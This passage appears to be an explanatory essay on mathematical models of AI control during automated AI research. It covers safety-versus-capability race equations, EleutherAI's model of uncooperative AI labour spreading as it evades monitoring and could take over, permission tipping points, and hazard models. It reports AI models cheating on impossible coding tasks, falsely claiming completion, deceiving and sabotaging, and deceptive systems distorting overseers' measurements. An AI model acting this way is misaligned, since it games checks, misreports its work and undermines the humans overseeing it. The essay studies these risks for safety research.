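dS/dt = c_S S^(1−β_S)(θkA)^λ_S

The constants c_S, λ_S and β_S play the same roles for safety research as c, λ and β do for capability. Safety labour is still proportional to A, because the same AI systems do both kinds of research. Growing capability therefore helps safety by supplying better researchers, but it also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

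When θ is constant, we can work out which effect is larger by comparing successive tenfold increases in capability. With λ − β = 0.39, each tenfold increase takes 10^(−0.39), or 41 percent, as long as the previous one. Safety research has ten times as much labour as it had during the previous increase, which multiplies its speed by 10^λ_S, ignoring any rise in difficulty. The amount of safety research done therefore changes by a factor of 10^(λ_S − 0.39) from one tenfold increase to the next.

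If λ_S is below 0.39, each tenfold increase in capability comes with less safety research than the one before, so the total is finite and S is still finite when capability becomes infinite. If λ_S is 0.39 or more, S rises without limit. But to keep up with capability, S must also rise tenfold each time, and because safety research gets harder, each tenfold rise takes 10^β_S times as much research as the previous one. So λ_S − 0.39 must be at least β_S. In general, S/A tends to zero if λ_S − β_S is below λ − β and rises without limit if it is above.

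Dividing the equation for S by the equation for A removes time and gives S directly as a function of capability. If both start at 1 and initially grow at the same speed, then

S^β_S = 1 + β_S(A^(λ_S − 0.39) − 1)/(λ_S − 0.39)

The table uses this formula with half the workforce on safety and invented values for the safety exponents. The last four columns give the value of S.

| Month | A | λ_S = 0.2, β_S = 1 | λ_S = 1, β_S = 1 | λ_S = 1.40, β_S = 1.01 | λ_S = 1.40, β_S = 0.8 |
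|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 | 10 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 14 |
| 41 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 110 | 1,000 | 4,580 |
| 43.7 | 1,000,000 | 5.9 | 7,490 | 1,000,000 | 28 million |
| 43.9 | blow-up | 6.3 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With λ_S = 0.2, safety improves about sixfold before the available time ends. With λ_S = 1 and β_S = 1, it improves enormously, but S/A falls from 1 to 0.60, then 0.11 and then 0.007. With λ_S = 1.40 and β_S = 0.8, S/A rises to 1.4, then 4.6 and then 28. Most of the divergence happens in the last three months. In the 41 months before that, the developer could have observed only a thousandfold range of capability.

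When safety research has the same exponents as capability research, S equals A throughout. This is an instance of the critical equality, λ_S − β_S = λ − β, at which a constant safety share θ does determine the limit of S/A. With the same constants in both equations, that limit is (θ/(1−θ))^1.39, which is 1 if half the workforce does safety research, 0.15 if a fifth does, and 0.017 if a twentieth does.

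Two fields of research are unlikely to satisfy this equality exactly, but coming close may be enough. Suppose λ_S − β_S is 0.37 instead of 0.39, with β_S = 1. In the long run, S/A then falls as A^(−0.02), so it loses only about a quarter of its value while capability grows a millionfold. Over that range, the share matters much more than the small difference in exponents, even though S/A eventually tends to zero.

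Comparing returns ratios instead of differences can give the wrong answer about whether safety keeps up with capability. If λ_S = 0.6 and β_S = 0.3, safety research has a returns ratio of 2, compared with 1.39 for capability research. Safety still falls behind because the difference λ_S − β_S is only 0.3.

### Removing the blow-up is not enough

A constant safety share leaves the blow-up in place, and a rising share does not always solve both problems. In the case from Li and colleagues described earlier, a lab moves an ever larger share of its labour to oversight, with λ = 2, β = 1 and all other constants set to 1. The share left for capability falls as A^(−1/2), which is exactly the threshold for this case, so the capability equation reduces to dA/dt = A and growth is exponential.

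For safety research they choose λ_S = 1 and β_S = 2, so dS/dt = θA/S. Multiplying both sides by 2S gives d(S²)/dt = 2θA = 2(A − √A), and integrating from a start at 1 gives

S² = 1 + 2(A − 1) − 4(√A − 1)

S is therefore close to √(2A) when capability A is high. It keeps growing as A does, but more slowly, so S/A tends to zero.

More safety labour would hardly help. With 99 percent of the workforce on safety, S is 140 when A is 10,000. It would be 141 if the entire workforce had done safety research from the beginning and capability had still grown just as fast. Safety falls behind because β_S = 2 means that each doubling of S takes four times as much research as the last, while the labour available for it only doubles each time capability does.

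When the share of effort diverted to safety rises, λ_S − β_S has to match λ(1−γ) − β instead of λ − β. At the threshold that removes the blow-up, λ(1−γ) − β is zero, so safety keeps pace if λ_S is at least β_S. With λ_S = 1 and β_S = 1, safety falls behind under any constant share, but a rising share at this threshold just meets the condition, and S/A settles at a constant.

In the counterexample, λ_S − β_S is −1. To lower the requirement that far, the developer would have to choose γ of at least 1, so capability could grow at most linearly. The weaker the returns to safety research, the more capability growth has to slow, and a policy that removes the blow-up may slow it far less than is needed for safety.

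### What a fixed share can still change

In almost every case of the race, the exponents alone determine whether S/A goes to zero. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that "nothing here shows that fixed safety spending is useless", and point out that a policy can change dates, the time available for intervention and performance over any finite period.

When λ_S = 1 and β_S = 1, the ratio S/A tends to zero under any constant share of research effort, but its value at a thousand times the starting capability depends heavily on that share.

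| Safety share | Months until A = 1,000 | S at that point | Months from A = 10 to A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 24 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 41 | 110 | 15 |
| 90% | 390 | 1,870 | 142 |

With 90 percent of effort on safety, S stays above A until capability reaches about 5,000. Raising the share from 50 to 90 percent gives 17 times as much safety research by the time capability reaches any given level. Safety research gets only 1.8 times as much labour, but capability takes 9.5 times as long to reach that level.

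The last column matters to anyone who has to respond from outside. Suppose a government takes a year to pass and enforce a rule, and starts when capability is ten times its initial level. With a 20 percent share, capability passes 1,000 before the rule takes effect, but with a 50 percent share, the rule takes effect about three months before capability reaches 1,000. A limit taken as capability approaches infinity doesn't capture that difference, and nobody expects the equations to hold in that range.

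The value of S/A also depends on the units of S and A, and deciding what value would be adequate requires a separate judgment. Li and colleagues recommend measuring λ_S and β_S alongside the safety budget.

### Does automated alignment research scale like capability research?

Li and colleagues do not estimate λ_S or β_S. The evidence from 2026 on how well AI systems can do alignment research is mostly indirect, and the most detailed argument is pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), all at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that alignment research contains more tasks that people cannot reliably check.

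Research tasks can be crisp, with clear criteria for success, or fuzzy, with room for reasonable experts to disagree. Capability researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and count how often it does so. They rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply about the powerful system.

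Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Supervision is harder when human judgement is systematically wrong, because training on human approval then teaches AI systems to produce work that only looks right. Bowkis and colleagues worry that flawed automated research could convince developers that a dangerous successor is safe. They set aside deliberate sabotage by the AI systems and consider only unintended errors.

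Several of their points can be expressed in the race equations, though they do not do this themselves. If people have to check the results, much of the AI labour may contribute little. If usable safety labour therefore grows only as A^s, λ_S becomes sλ_S in the equations. With λ_S = 1.40 and β_S = 0.8, the most favourable case in the race table, safety falls behind once s drops below 0.85.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as systems become more capable, because the systems' outputs get more complex and more misaligned strategies become possible. But in the equation for S, difficulty depends only on how far safety research has already advanced. If a tenfold increase in capability also made safety research more than about 1.6 times as hard, the favourable case would become a losing one.

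Correlated errors limit how much a developer can learn from a large amount of research. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents produce ten papers, each suggesting that the next system is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong. Under a standard statistical formula, if the errors in every pair of results have a correlation of 0.3, ten results are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 3.3. Automation makes it easy to go from ten papers to a thousand, but in this case the extra 990 add very little.

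The equations treat S as known, so they leave out the problem of undetected errors. A developer might believe it is in the most favourable column of the race table when it is actually in a losing one. Current systems do make such errors, especially on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples. They acknowledge that people can still catch many of these errors fairly easily and that human research contains errors too, but they claim that errors in research done by AI will be harder for people to spot.

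The argument depends heavily on how much developers can learn from failures they survive. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks a safe version of this process, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a system that causes a catastrophe before anyone notices. But developers learn from smaller failures, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Alignment research has a better feedback loop than Bowkis and colleagues think if those lessons carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, but not if stronger systems fail in new ways.

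Two approaches might also improve the returns. Developers could train AI systems on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but verifying that it has requires judging the original task. They could also break a hard judgement into easier parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim until a person has to judge only one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of this kind cannot properly recombine uncertain, correlated judgements. Progress on either approach would raise λ_S, so research can partly change the exponent.

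Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, makes the more basic objection that under full automation, building the AI system that takes over alignment research is the last alignment work people do, so everything afterwards depends on whether they did it well. In the race between capability and safety, a flawed handover could make high returns to automated safety research worthless, because the systems would be working towards the wrong goal. Conitzer favours getting some help from capable AI, and thinks an automated process is better than nothing if self-improvement goes ahead anyway, but he calls relying on it for safety a "Hail Mary".

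A single pair of exponents may also be too crude. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* treats robustness and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as separate kinds of safety research and examines how far AI systems could automate each. Fast progress in one kind might not make up for slow progress in another.

Measurements inside AI companies show that automation can be uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of autonomous agents at 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. All three are engineering tasks with fairly clear outcomes, so differences in how clearly success is defined do not fully explain the variation. The figures do not establish how agents compare on alignment research, but they make it risky to assume that λ_S equals λ.

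OpenAI also reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026, through new hires and researchers who moved from other areas, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area at OpenAI. But the safety share of workweeks rose only if total workweeks grew by less than 77 percent. Workweeks also measure human labour, while θ in the race equations is a share of automated labour, which can move differently. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62 percent between September and October. If most of that extra use went to capability research, the safety share of total effort could fall even as more people worked on safety. Chan and colleagues want governments to require frontier AI companies to report how they allocate research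 spending, which would help show whether the safety share is rising or falling.

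## What if the strength of control itself changes as AI does more of the work?

A race model with fixed safety shares assumes that the AI systems assigned to safety research help with it. But if AI systems build the monitors, run the audits and train their successors, the strength of control depends on how many of them cooperate. Weak control lets uncooperative behaviour spread, which weakens control further.

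In 2026 the AI research group EleutherAI published a model of this feedback. Control strength in the model rises or falls with the share of AI labour that is uncooperative, instead of being a constant that the modeller picks.

### Two pools of AI labour

The model divides the AI labour that goes into building more AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool. A sufficiently thorough later audit would flag uncooperative work as misbehaviour, and such work tends to produce successor systems that also misbehave. Cooperative work would pass the audit and tends to produce successors that behave well. The model classifies labour by task rather than by system, so a system that misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks contributes to both pools.

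Each pool reproduces itself, but cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident. EleutherAI calls this leakage, and k is the fraction of cooperative reproduction that becomes uncooperative. For example, a well-meaning team might reward a model for good results without noticing that it cheated to get them. Nothing leaks in the other direction, because accidents rarely make a system easier to oversee. Only detection and repair can shrink the uncooperative pool's share.

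Human developers leak too, but the model holds the amount of human labour constant, so they matter less as AI labour grows. The model counts AI labour as equal to human labour when removing the AI would halve the speed of AI development.

### Automation growth as the clock

EleutherAI's model uses σ (sigma), the natural logarithm of AI labour relative to today's level, in place of calendar time. It does not predict how fast AI labour will grow. Each doubling of AI labour adds 0.69 to σ, whether it takes a month or a decade.

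Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour, and f the uncooperative share of newly produced AI labour. If the total grows by 1 percent, q moves by 1 percent of the difference between f and q. So dq/dσ = f − q, and the speed of growth has dropped out. Companies also retire old systems, which makes the pool change faster than growth alone would, so the full equation includes a turnover rate v:

dq/dσ = v(f − q)

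The central value of v is 1.75, based on a major model release about every six months. The value of v affects how quickly the share moves but not where it settles.

The improvement coefficient g and the growth exponent p therefore don't appear in this model. An intelligence explosion and a slow takeoff go through the same sequence of uncooperative shares, but on different dates. In models that subtract control from growth, by contrast, the two rates directly offset each other. The sequence stays the same only if monitoring, repair and the replacement of old systems all speed up along with automation.

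### What determines the uncooperative share

The rest of the equation gives the uncooperative share of new labour:

f = (1 − O)(L + nq)/N

L is the total leakage from cooperative AI and from people. If h is the ratio of human to AI labour and people leak at rate k_h, then L = k(1 − q) + k_h × h. The next term, nq, is the uncooperative pool's own reproduction, where n is how effectively it reproduces relative to the cooperative pool.

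O is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both found and fixed, and it represents control strength. The model applies O to both leakage and the uncooperative pool's reproduction, so only a fraction 1 − O of each gets through. N is new labour from all sources. The model subtracts from N any work that a repair destroys, as when a filter discards an output, but not work that a repair salvages, as when a developer retrains a faulty model.

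The central estimates for today are 5 percent for q, 5 for h, 1 for n, 0.28 for O and 0.062 for both leakage rates. Before repairs, about 74 percent of the uncooperative flow comes from human leakage, 14 percent from the leakage of cooperative AI, and 12 percent from uncooperative AI reproducing itself. After repairs, about 5 percent of new labour is uncooperative, so the share is roughly stable.

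If we remove the human labour and change nothing else, about 8 percent of new labour is uncooperative and the share starts to rise, even though AI systems leak no more than people did. This happens because people no longer dilute the uncooperative pool's reproduction. EleutherAI therefore predicts that observed misbehaviour will turn upwards as AI takes over development, unless people put more effort into detecting and fixing it.

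### A simplified steady state

A simplified version of the model makes the role of O easier to see. Suppose that both pools reproduce equally well (n = 1), people contribute nothing, repairs destroy no work, and O is constant. Total new labour N is then 1, and the share stops changing when

q = (1 − O)(k(1 − q) + q)

Solving for q gives

q = (1 − O)k/(O + (1 − O)k)

| Repaired fraction O | k = 0.025 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.10 |
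|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 10% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 31% | 47% |

The odds of a task being uncooperative, q/(1 − q), equal k(1 − O)/O. Halving leakage halves those odds. Repair has a less even effect. When k is 0.05, cutting O from 0.5 to 0.3 roughly doubles the uncooperative share, and cutting O further to 0.1 triples it. With no repair at all, any positive leakage drives the share to 100 percent, because labour moves only from cooperative to uncooperative.

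If uncooperative work reproduces better than cooperative work, it can spread without any leakage. A small uncooperative pool grows when n(1 − O) is above 1, much as an epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new case. At O = 0.28, n would have to exceed 1.39.

### When repair depends on who does the monitoring

In the full model, O depends on the balance between opposing stocks that accumulate over time. Monitoring by people and cooperative AI adds to a stock of documented misbehaviour, which developers fix at a rate ρ (rho). The opposing stock is behaviour that monitoring doesn't cover. It grows with automation, because larger and more complex systems are harder to check, and it grows further when uncooperative AI evades detection. The model represents evasion by a single number, its productivity relative to monitoring, with a central value of 2.

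In the long run, developers have fixed a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the misbehaviour they have documented, which is 56 percent at the central value ρ = 1.27. The fraction of misbehaviour that they document is harder to hold constant. Per unit of automation, cooperative AI adds monitoring in proportion to 1 − q, while growing complexity adds about 1 unit of uncovered behaviour and evasion adds another 2q. The documented fraction is therefore about (1 − q)/(2 + q).

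That expression is 50 percent when all AI labour is cooperative, 43 percent when a tenth is uncooperative and 33 percent when a quarter is. Multiplying by 0.56 gives repaired fractions of 28, 24 and 19 percent. Control weakens as the uncooperative pool grows because fewer systems work on monitoring and more work against it.

If O stayed at 0.28, the simplified formula with k = 0.062 would give an uncooperative share of 14 percent. Letting O respond raises the steady state to about 19 percent. Including destroyed work raises it to 25 percent, because the cooperative pool no longer gets that labour back. EleutherAI puts destroyed work at 70 percent of everything that repairs intercept and reports that its results depend only weakly on this figure, but a change from 19 to 25 percent is not negligible.

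### Where the parameters come from

The calibration starts with rates of misbehaviour that AI companies have measured. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 4.8 percent of production traffic for its o3 model and 1.6 percent for the later GPT-5.2. Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated coding and research tasks, though the rate fell to fractions of a percent in more natural scenarios. EleutherAI settles on a detected rate of 2.5 percent and assumes that monitoring catches half of all misbehaviour, which makes the true share 5 percent.

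The assumption of one half is weak. It is based on experiments in which monitors caught between 30 and 90 percent of agents pursuing hidden side tasks, and on the roughly 43 percent of security breaches that organisations detect themselves.

Nobody has measured leakage. EleutherAI infers it by assuming that the present 5 percent is an equilibrium and calculating how much leakage would balance the present level of repair. The value of 0.062 is therefore uncertain, because both the true share and the repaired fraction are uncertain. In the model, leakage is also constant and the same for AI developers as for human ones, although more capable systems might pursue broader goals that conflict with oversight more often.

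The repair rate has better support. Five recent reports on Anthropic's models give scores for several model generations on the same behavioural test, and the scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months. Dividing an assumed five-month doubling time for AI labour by that half-life gives ρ ≈ 1.27.

With this division, the speed of self-improvement matters in the model again, because faster growth weakens control when some part of control depends on how fast people work. Suppose that AI labour later doubles every three months, but repairs still take four months to halve a known problem because people have to approve them. Then ρ falls to about 0.76 and, with the other central values unchanged, the share keeps drifting upwards instead of settling at 25 percent. If AI labour doubles every seven months instead, ρ is about 1.8 and the share settles near 20 percent.

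The weakest assumption is that all misbehaviour propagates itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that most of today's misbehaviour does not, but expects this to change. Without self-propagation, the uncooperative share stays near 5 percent. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the self-propagating pool ends up at about 1.5 percent of AI labour. The 25 percent result therefore applies mainly to a future in which bad behaviour spreads from one AI system to the next.

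### The central run

On the central estimates, AI labour overtakes human labour after 2.3 doublings, or about a year, but this crossover has no special effect. The uncooperative share passes 10 percent roughly 1.4 years later, when AI labour is about ten times human labour. It then rises slowly towards 25 percent, passing 20 percent only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour.

EleutherAI treats 10 percent as the threshold for high risk and admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Above that line the model also becomes less reliable, because it leaves out how developers would respond to rising misbehaviour and how a large uncooperative pool might try to sabotage or capture the cooperative one. It also assumes that repairs never hit cooperative work by mistake, so it understates the harm from aggressive monitoring. We can read the plateau at 25 percent as evidence that the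 central run leaves the safe region, but the exact value means little.

The plateau is also fragile. It disappears, and the uncooperative share climbs to 100 percent, if leakage is just over 0.08 instead of 0.062, or if uncooperative labour has a reproduction advantage of 5 percent. With O fixed at 0.28, a small uncooperative pool needed an advantage of 39 percent to spread by itself, so the system is much easier to destabilise when control depends on cooperation.

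The difference between a high plateau and complete takeover matters less than it seems, because the share climbs extremely slowly. With the 5 percent advantage, the climb is slowest between 40 and 50 percent, where the share gains only about a third of a percentage point each time AI labour doubles. Crossing that stretch takes around thirty doublings, a billionfold increase in labour. EleutherAI also attaches no importance to the difference.

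### What would keep the share below 10 percent

EleutherAI changes one parameter at a time and asks how far it has to move to bring the long-run share below the line.

| Change from the central run | Size of change needed |
|---|---|
| Lower leakage | about half the estimate |
| Weaker self-propagation of uncooperative labour | about 30% below cooperative labour |
| More productive monitoring | about 3 times |
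| Faster repair of documented misbehaviour | about 6 times |

The first two changes would mostly be good luck, since they would mean alignment is easier than the central estimate suggests. Developers can work directly on the last two, and tripling monitoring effort gives the same result as monitoring being naturally three times as productive. EleutherAI bases a recommendation for more safety spending on that threefold figure.

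Repair has sharply diminishing returns because developers can only fix problems they have found. Even instant repair of every documented problem would leave the uncooperative share at about 8 percent. Monitoring doesn't face the same limit, since it increases the number of problems developers can fix.

A lower uncooperative share today, more careful human developers or better human monitors would each delay the rise in the uncooperative share, but it would still reach the same plateau because people's contribution fades as AI systems take over nearly all the work. This assumes that the AI systems' leakage and repair rates stay constant. If careful early work produced AI systems that leaked less, it would have a lasting effect.

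Very high leakage is much harder to offset. EleutherAI uses a leakage of 0.9 to represent the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a new generation of AI systems is almost entirely uncooperative. In the simplified formula, keeping the share at 10 percent would require repairing 89 percent of misbehaviour, compared with 36 percent when leakage is 0.062. In the full model, raising both monitoring productivity and the repair rate thirtyfold still leaves the share slightly above 10 percent.

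### The spread of outcomes

Because many parameters are uncertain, EleutherAI also ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeatedly drawing random values for seven of them and solving the model each time. In 35 percent of the draws, the uncooperative share ends below 10 percent.

The 35 percent depends on the input ranges as well as the equations. For example, the reproduction rate n is equally likely to take any value between 0.85 and 1.35, so uncooperative labour has an advantage in 70 percent of the draws, although the central estimate gives it none. There is no strong evidence for either choice. A range of 0.65 to 1.15 would have produced more good outcomes. Leakage also has a long upper tail, with 18 percent of draws between 0.22 and 0.95.

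EleutherAI classifies each world by its final share at σ = 220. By then AI labour has grown by a factor of about 10^95, far more than any physical system could. Some worlds may therefore count as failures because of events that could never happen. This is probably true of only a minority of the failures, since many come early. Among the worlds that end above 20 percent, half cross that level by the time AI labour is about ten times human labour. A quarter cross it within about five months of AI labour overtaking human labour, and another quarter take more than three years.

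Fluctuations in the self-propagation and leakage rates make good outcomes less likely, because a bad period can push the share past the line and good periods add little safety to offset that risk. When the rates vary over time by 20 percent, the proportion of good outcomes falls from 35 percent to between 25 and 29 percent, depending on how common extreme swings are. When they vary by 40 percent, it falls to between 20 and 27 percent.

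Uncooperative behaviour may also evolve. The model uses one reproduction rate for the whole uncooperative pool, but some kinds of misbehaviour will spread better than others. In an invented example, leakage produces equal amounts of two kinds, with n = 0.8 and n = 1.2, and developers repair 28 percent of each. The second kind ends up about three times as common as the first, so the average rate rises above 1. EleutherAI thinks a model with several pools would be a worthwhile improvement, though it would need many more parameters that nobody has measured.

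### Can developers see which path they are on?

Observed misbehaviour usually rises when true misbehaviour does. New uncooperative labour needs time to weaken monitoring, so a sudden increase tends to show up before control deteriorates. In the simulated worlds, the chance of a good outcome is 35 percent overall. It rises to 60 percent if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's level when AI labour overtakes human labour, and falls to 29 percent if it is higher. The same comparison is more informative when AI labour is five times human labour, with chances of 79 and 22 percent.

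A clean record is weak reassurance, though, because for every good path in the simulations there is a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. In the central run, observed misbehaviour rises only from 2.5 to about 8 percent while the true share rises from 5 to 25 percent.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter explanation of the model, responds to the worry that deceptive systems would break such a simple model. It argues that a deceptive system can distort the measurements much more easily than it can change the underlying rates of leakage and propagation. That may be true, but people have to estimate those rates from the measurements. If a system distorts the measurements, developers may put the wrong rates into the equations, even if the equations are correct.

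### A tipping point for permission

Control can also fail abruptly. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) gives capability and control separate tipping points. Its control variable is permission, the probability that a gate on the system works when people need it.

Capability in their model lies between 0 and 1 and follows dA/dt = F(A) − A, where the curve F starts at zero and flattens out. Capability sustains itself if the slope of F at zero is above 1 and dies out otherwise. For example, F(A) = 1 − e^(−2A) has a slope of 2 at zero, and capability settles at about 0.80. Capability cannot grow without limit, so the model describes how a capability appears better than it describes runaway improvement.

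The gate holds only if supervisors can distinguish at least as many kinds of behaviour as the system exhibits. V is the coverage of supervision and B is the diversity of behaviour, both in bits. Investment adds to V, but V loses a fixed fraction each year to staff turnover, outdated standards and new models. When V falls below B, supervision starts to become less effective, which Li and Lu represent as extra decay.

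In an invented example, B is 10 bits, investment adds 6 bits a year, and decay is 50 percent a year normally but 100 percent below B. Supervision that starts above 10 bits settles at 6/0.5 = 12 bits and holds, while supervision that starts below 10 bits with the same budget settles at 6/1.0 = 6 bits and fails. Keeping a working gate takes an investment of just over 5 bits a year, but restoring a failed one takes more than 10. A temporary lapse can therefore cause a permanent loss of control unless somebody increases the budget substantially.

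EleutherAI's central run has no such sudden drop, because evasion weakens monitoring gradually. The two models differ because they make different assumptions about how supervision fails, and neither has data that could show which is right.

Li and Lu also conclude that the cost of supervision depends more on the scope of a system's tasks than on its capability. For a task space of size M, the diversity of behaviour is at most log₂(1 + M), so going from a thousand kinds of task to a million only doubles the maximum. They concede that measured audit costs grow faster than this, which makes their formula too optimistic for systems with a very wide scope.

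Li and Lu's main claim, that more capability does not bring more control, is largely built into their model, which treats the productivity of supervision as a constant that more capable AI cannot raise. They leave open what would happen if AI auditors improved along with the systems they check, the case EleutherAI tries to model. Li and Lu also insist that the gate must be independent of the system behind it, which is hard to achieve once AI systems do most of the monitoring. They report that none of their claims has been verified on a real system.

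### A boundary between containment and runaway

A third model comes from research on cyberattacks against financial institutions. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) let an attacker's capability and a defender's prevention grow together. A curve divides the possible combinations of the two into two regions. The hazard collapses if the system starts in one region and grows without limit if it starts in the other.

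Such a boundary appears when a system has a saddle point, a balance point that the system approaches from some directions and moves away from in others. In an invented example, let x and y be the amounts by which attack and prevention exceed their balanced levels, with dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = −x. Each side's excess then reduces the other's, and the difference x − y grows as e^t. If attack starts at 1.1 and prevention at 1.0, attack eventually grows without limit. If the starting values are swapped, prevention does. In both cases, the initial difference of 0.1 grows to 2.0 after three units of time.

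This kind of model has no single threshold for control strength, because the prevention needed depends on how capable the attacker already is. The unstable level under subtractive control is a similar boundary, but there only capability changes. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the defender can also cross the boundary by building up prevention, and the outcome depends on how fast prevention grows relative to the attacker's supply of new opportunities.

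People have to keep renewing detection as attackers improve, but prevention can remove a dangerous option for good. Suppose detection costs 1 unit a year now and future costs are discounted at 10 percent a year. Its total discounted cost is 10 units if the attacker stays the same, but 50 if the attacker's growth makes detection 8 percent more expensive every year. Deleting a credential that no system needs costs the same in both cases.

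In EleutherAI's model, growing automation dilutes every past fix, so all repair works more like detection. The model may therefore be too pessimistic about permanent restrictions, such as never giving research agents access to certain systems. Nagaraj and Lee's model is also limited as a guide to self-improving AI. It is deterministic, its parameters are illustrative, and its attacker is separate from the defender, whereas uncooperative AI systems might be doing part of the defender's work.

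## When does safety progress outpace the growth of risk?

Safety research can lower the hazard (the chance of catastrophe per unit of time) at each level of capability without changing how fast capability grows.

### The hazard model and its threshold

Let h(t) be the hazard at time t. Adding it up from the start gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the probability of surviving that long is

survival = exp(−H(t))

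A constant hazard of 2 percent a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.2 after ten years, so the probability of surviving that long is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that lasting survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard stays finite. The hazard must therefore fall towards zero, and a fall as 1/t is too slow because the total still grows without limit.

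Suppose that capability grows exponentially at rate g and that the hazard is proportional to capability. Safety research meanwhile lowers the hazard of any given capability level at rate b. The hazard and its total are then

h(t) = h₀e^((g−b)t)

H(t) = h₀(e^((g−b)t) − 1)/(g − b)

If b is above g, the exponential decays to zero and the total approaches h₀/(b − g). If b equals g, the hazard stays at h₀, and if b is below g, the hazard keeps growing. In both of these cases the total grows without limit, so a catastrophe is eventually certain.

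The table gives the probability of a catastrophe within each period, assuming a starting hazard of 2 percent a year and g = 0.7 a year, which roughly doubles capability every year.

| b (per year) | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 29% | 72% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 47% | 99.5% | 100% |

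The rows for 0.8 and 0.6 lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but the probability of surviving five years is almost the same in both. Surviving that long is therefore weak evidence that safety research is outpacing the growth of risk.

The risk of catastrophe can remain high even above the threshold. The starting hazard does not affect the threshold, but it determines how much risk remains above it. With a starting hazard of 20 percent a year, b = 1.03 still leaves a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. With a starting hazard of 2 percent a year, b must exceed g by about 0.19 to keep the all-time risk below 10 percent.

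Comparing b with g also assumes that danger rises in proportion to capability. If it rises with the square of capability, b must exceed 2g, or 1.4 in the example, so even a b of 1.03 is too low. In a 2019 draft about whole economies, Aschenbrenner similarly concluded that it may be impossible to avert a catastrophe if risk rises steeply with scale and the returns to research diminish quickly.

### State hazard and step hazard

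Whether slowing capability growth helps safety research catch up depends on the source of the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) explains Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition, as with asteroid strikes, and step risks, which spike around a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent system.

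In AI development, the hazard from existing systems is a state hazard, and the hazard from jumps in capability is a step hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the effects of speed by adding up the hazard over capability levels instead of months. Crossing a small range dA takes a time of dA/speed, so without any safety progress

H = ∫ state(A)/speed dA + ∫ step(A) dA

Halving the speed of development doubles the first integral. It leaves the second unchanged because the step hazard is lower in each month but there are more months. The total step hazard falls only if something else changes, most likely safety knowledge, which has longer to accumulate.

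In a hypothetical example, capability has to cross a dangerous range, and the risk ends once it has. Without safety research, the state hazard is 1 percent a year throughout the range, and the steps across it carry a total hazard of 0.1. Safety research lowers both hazards at rate b.

| b (per year) | Risk if crossing takes 10 years | Risk if crossing takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 26% |
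| 0.1 | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 7.1% |

Without safety progress, going slowly only adds exposure. At b = 0.2, the slower crossing still raises the total state hazard from 0.043 to 0.049, but developers take the later steps with better safeguards, which cuts the total step hazard from 0.043 to 0.025.

Rushed steps might also be disproportionately dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the step hazard per unit of time depend on speed raised to a power ζ (zeta), so the total hazard over a given range varies as speed^(ζ−1). At ζ = 1, which Charles Jones assumes in his models of growth and catastrophe, speed has no direct effect on the total. Halving the speed halves the total if ζ = 2 but raises it by 41 percent if ζ = 0.5. The right value of ζ depends on whether running ten experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another.

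Models with only state hazard can produce strange results. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter imagined that growth stopped for a thousand years. The model under discussion seemed to hold the hazard constant throughout, but the commenter expected the hazard to drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies.

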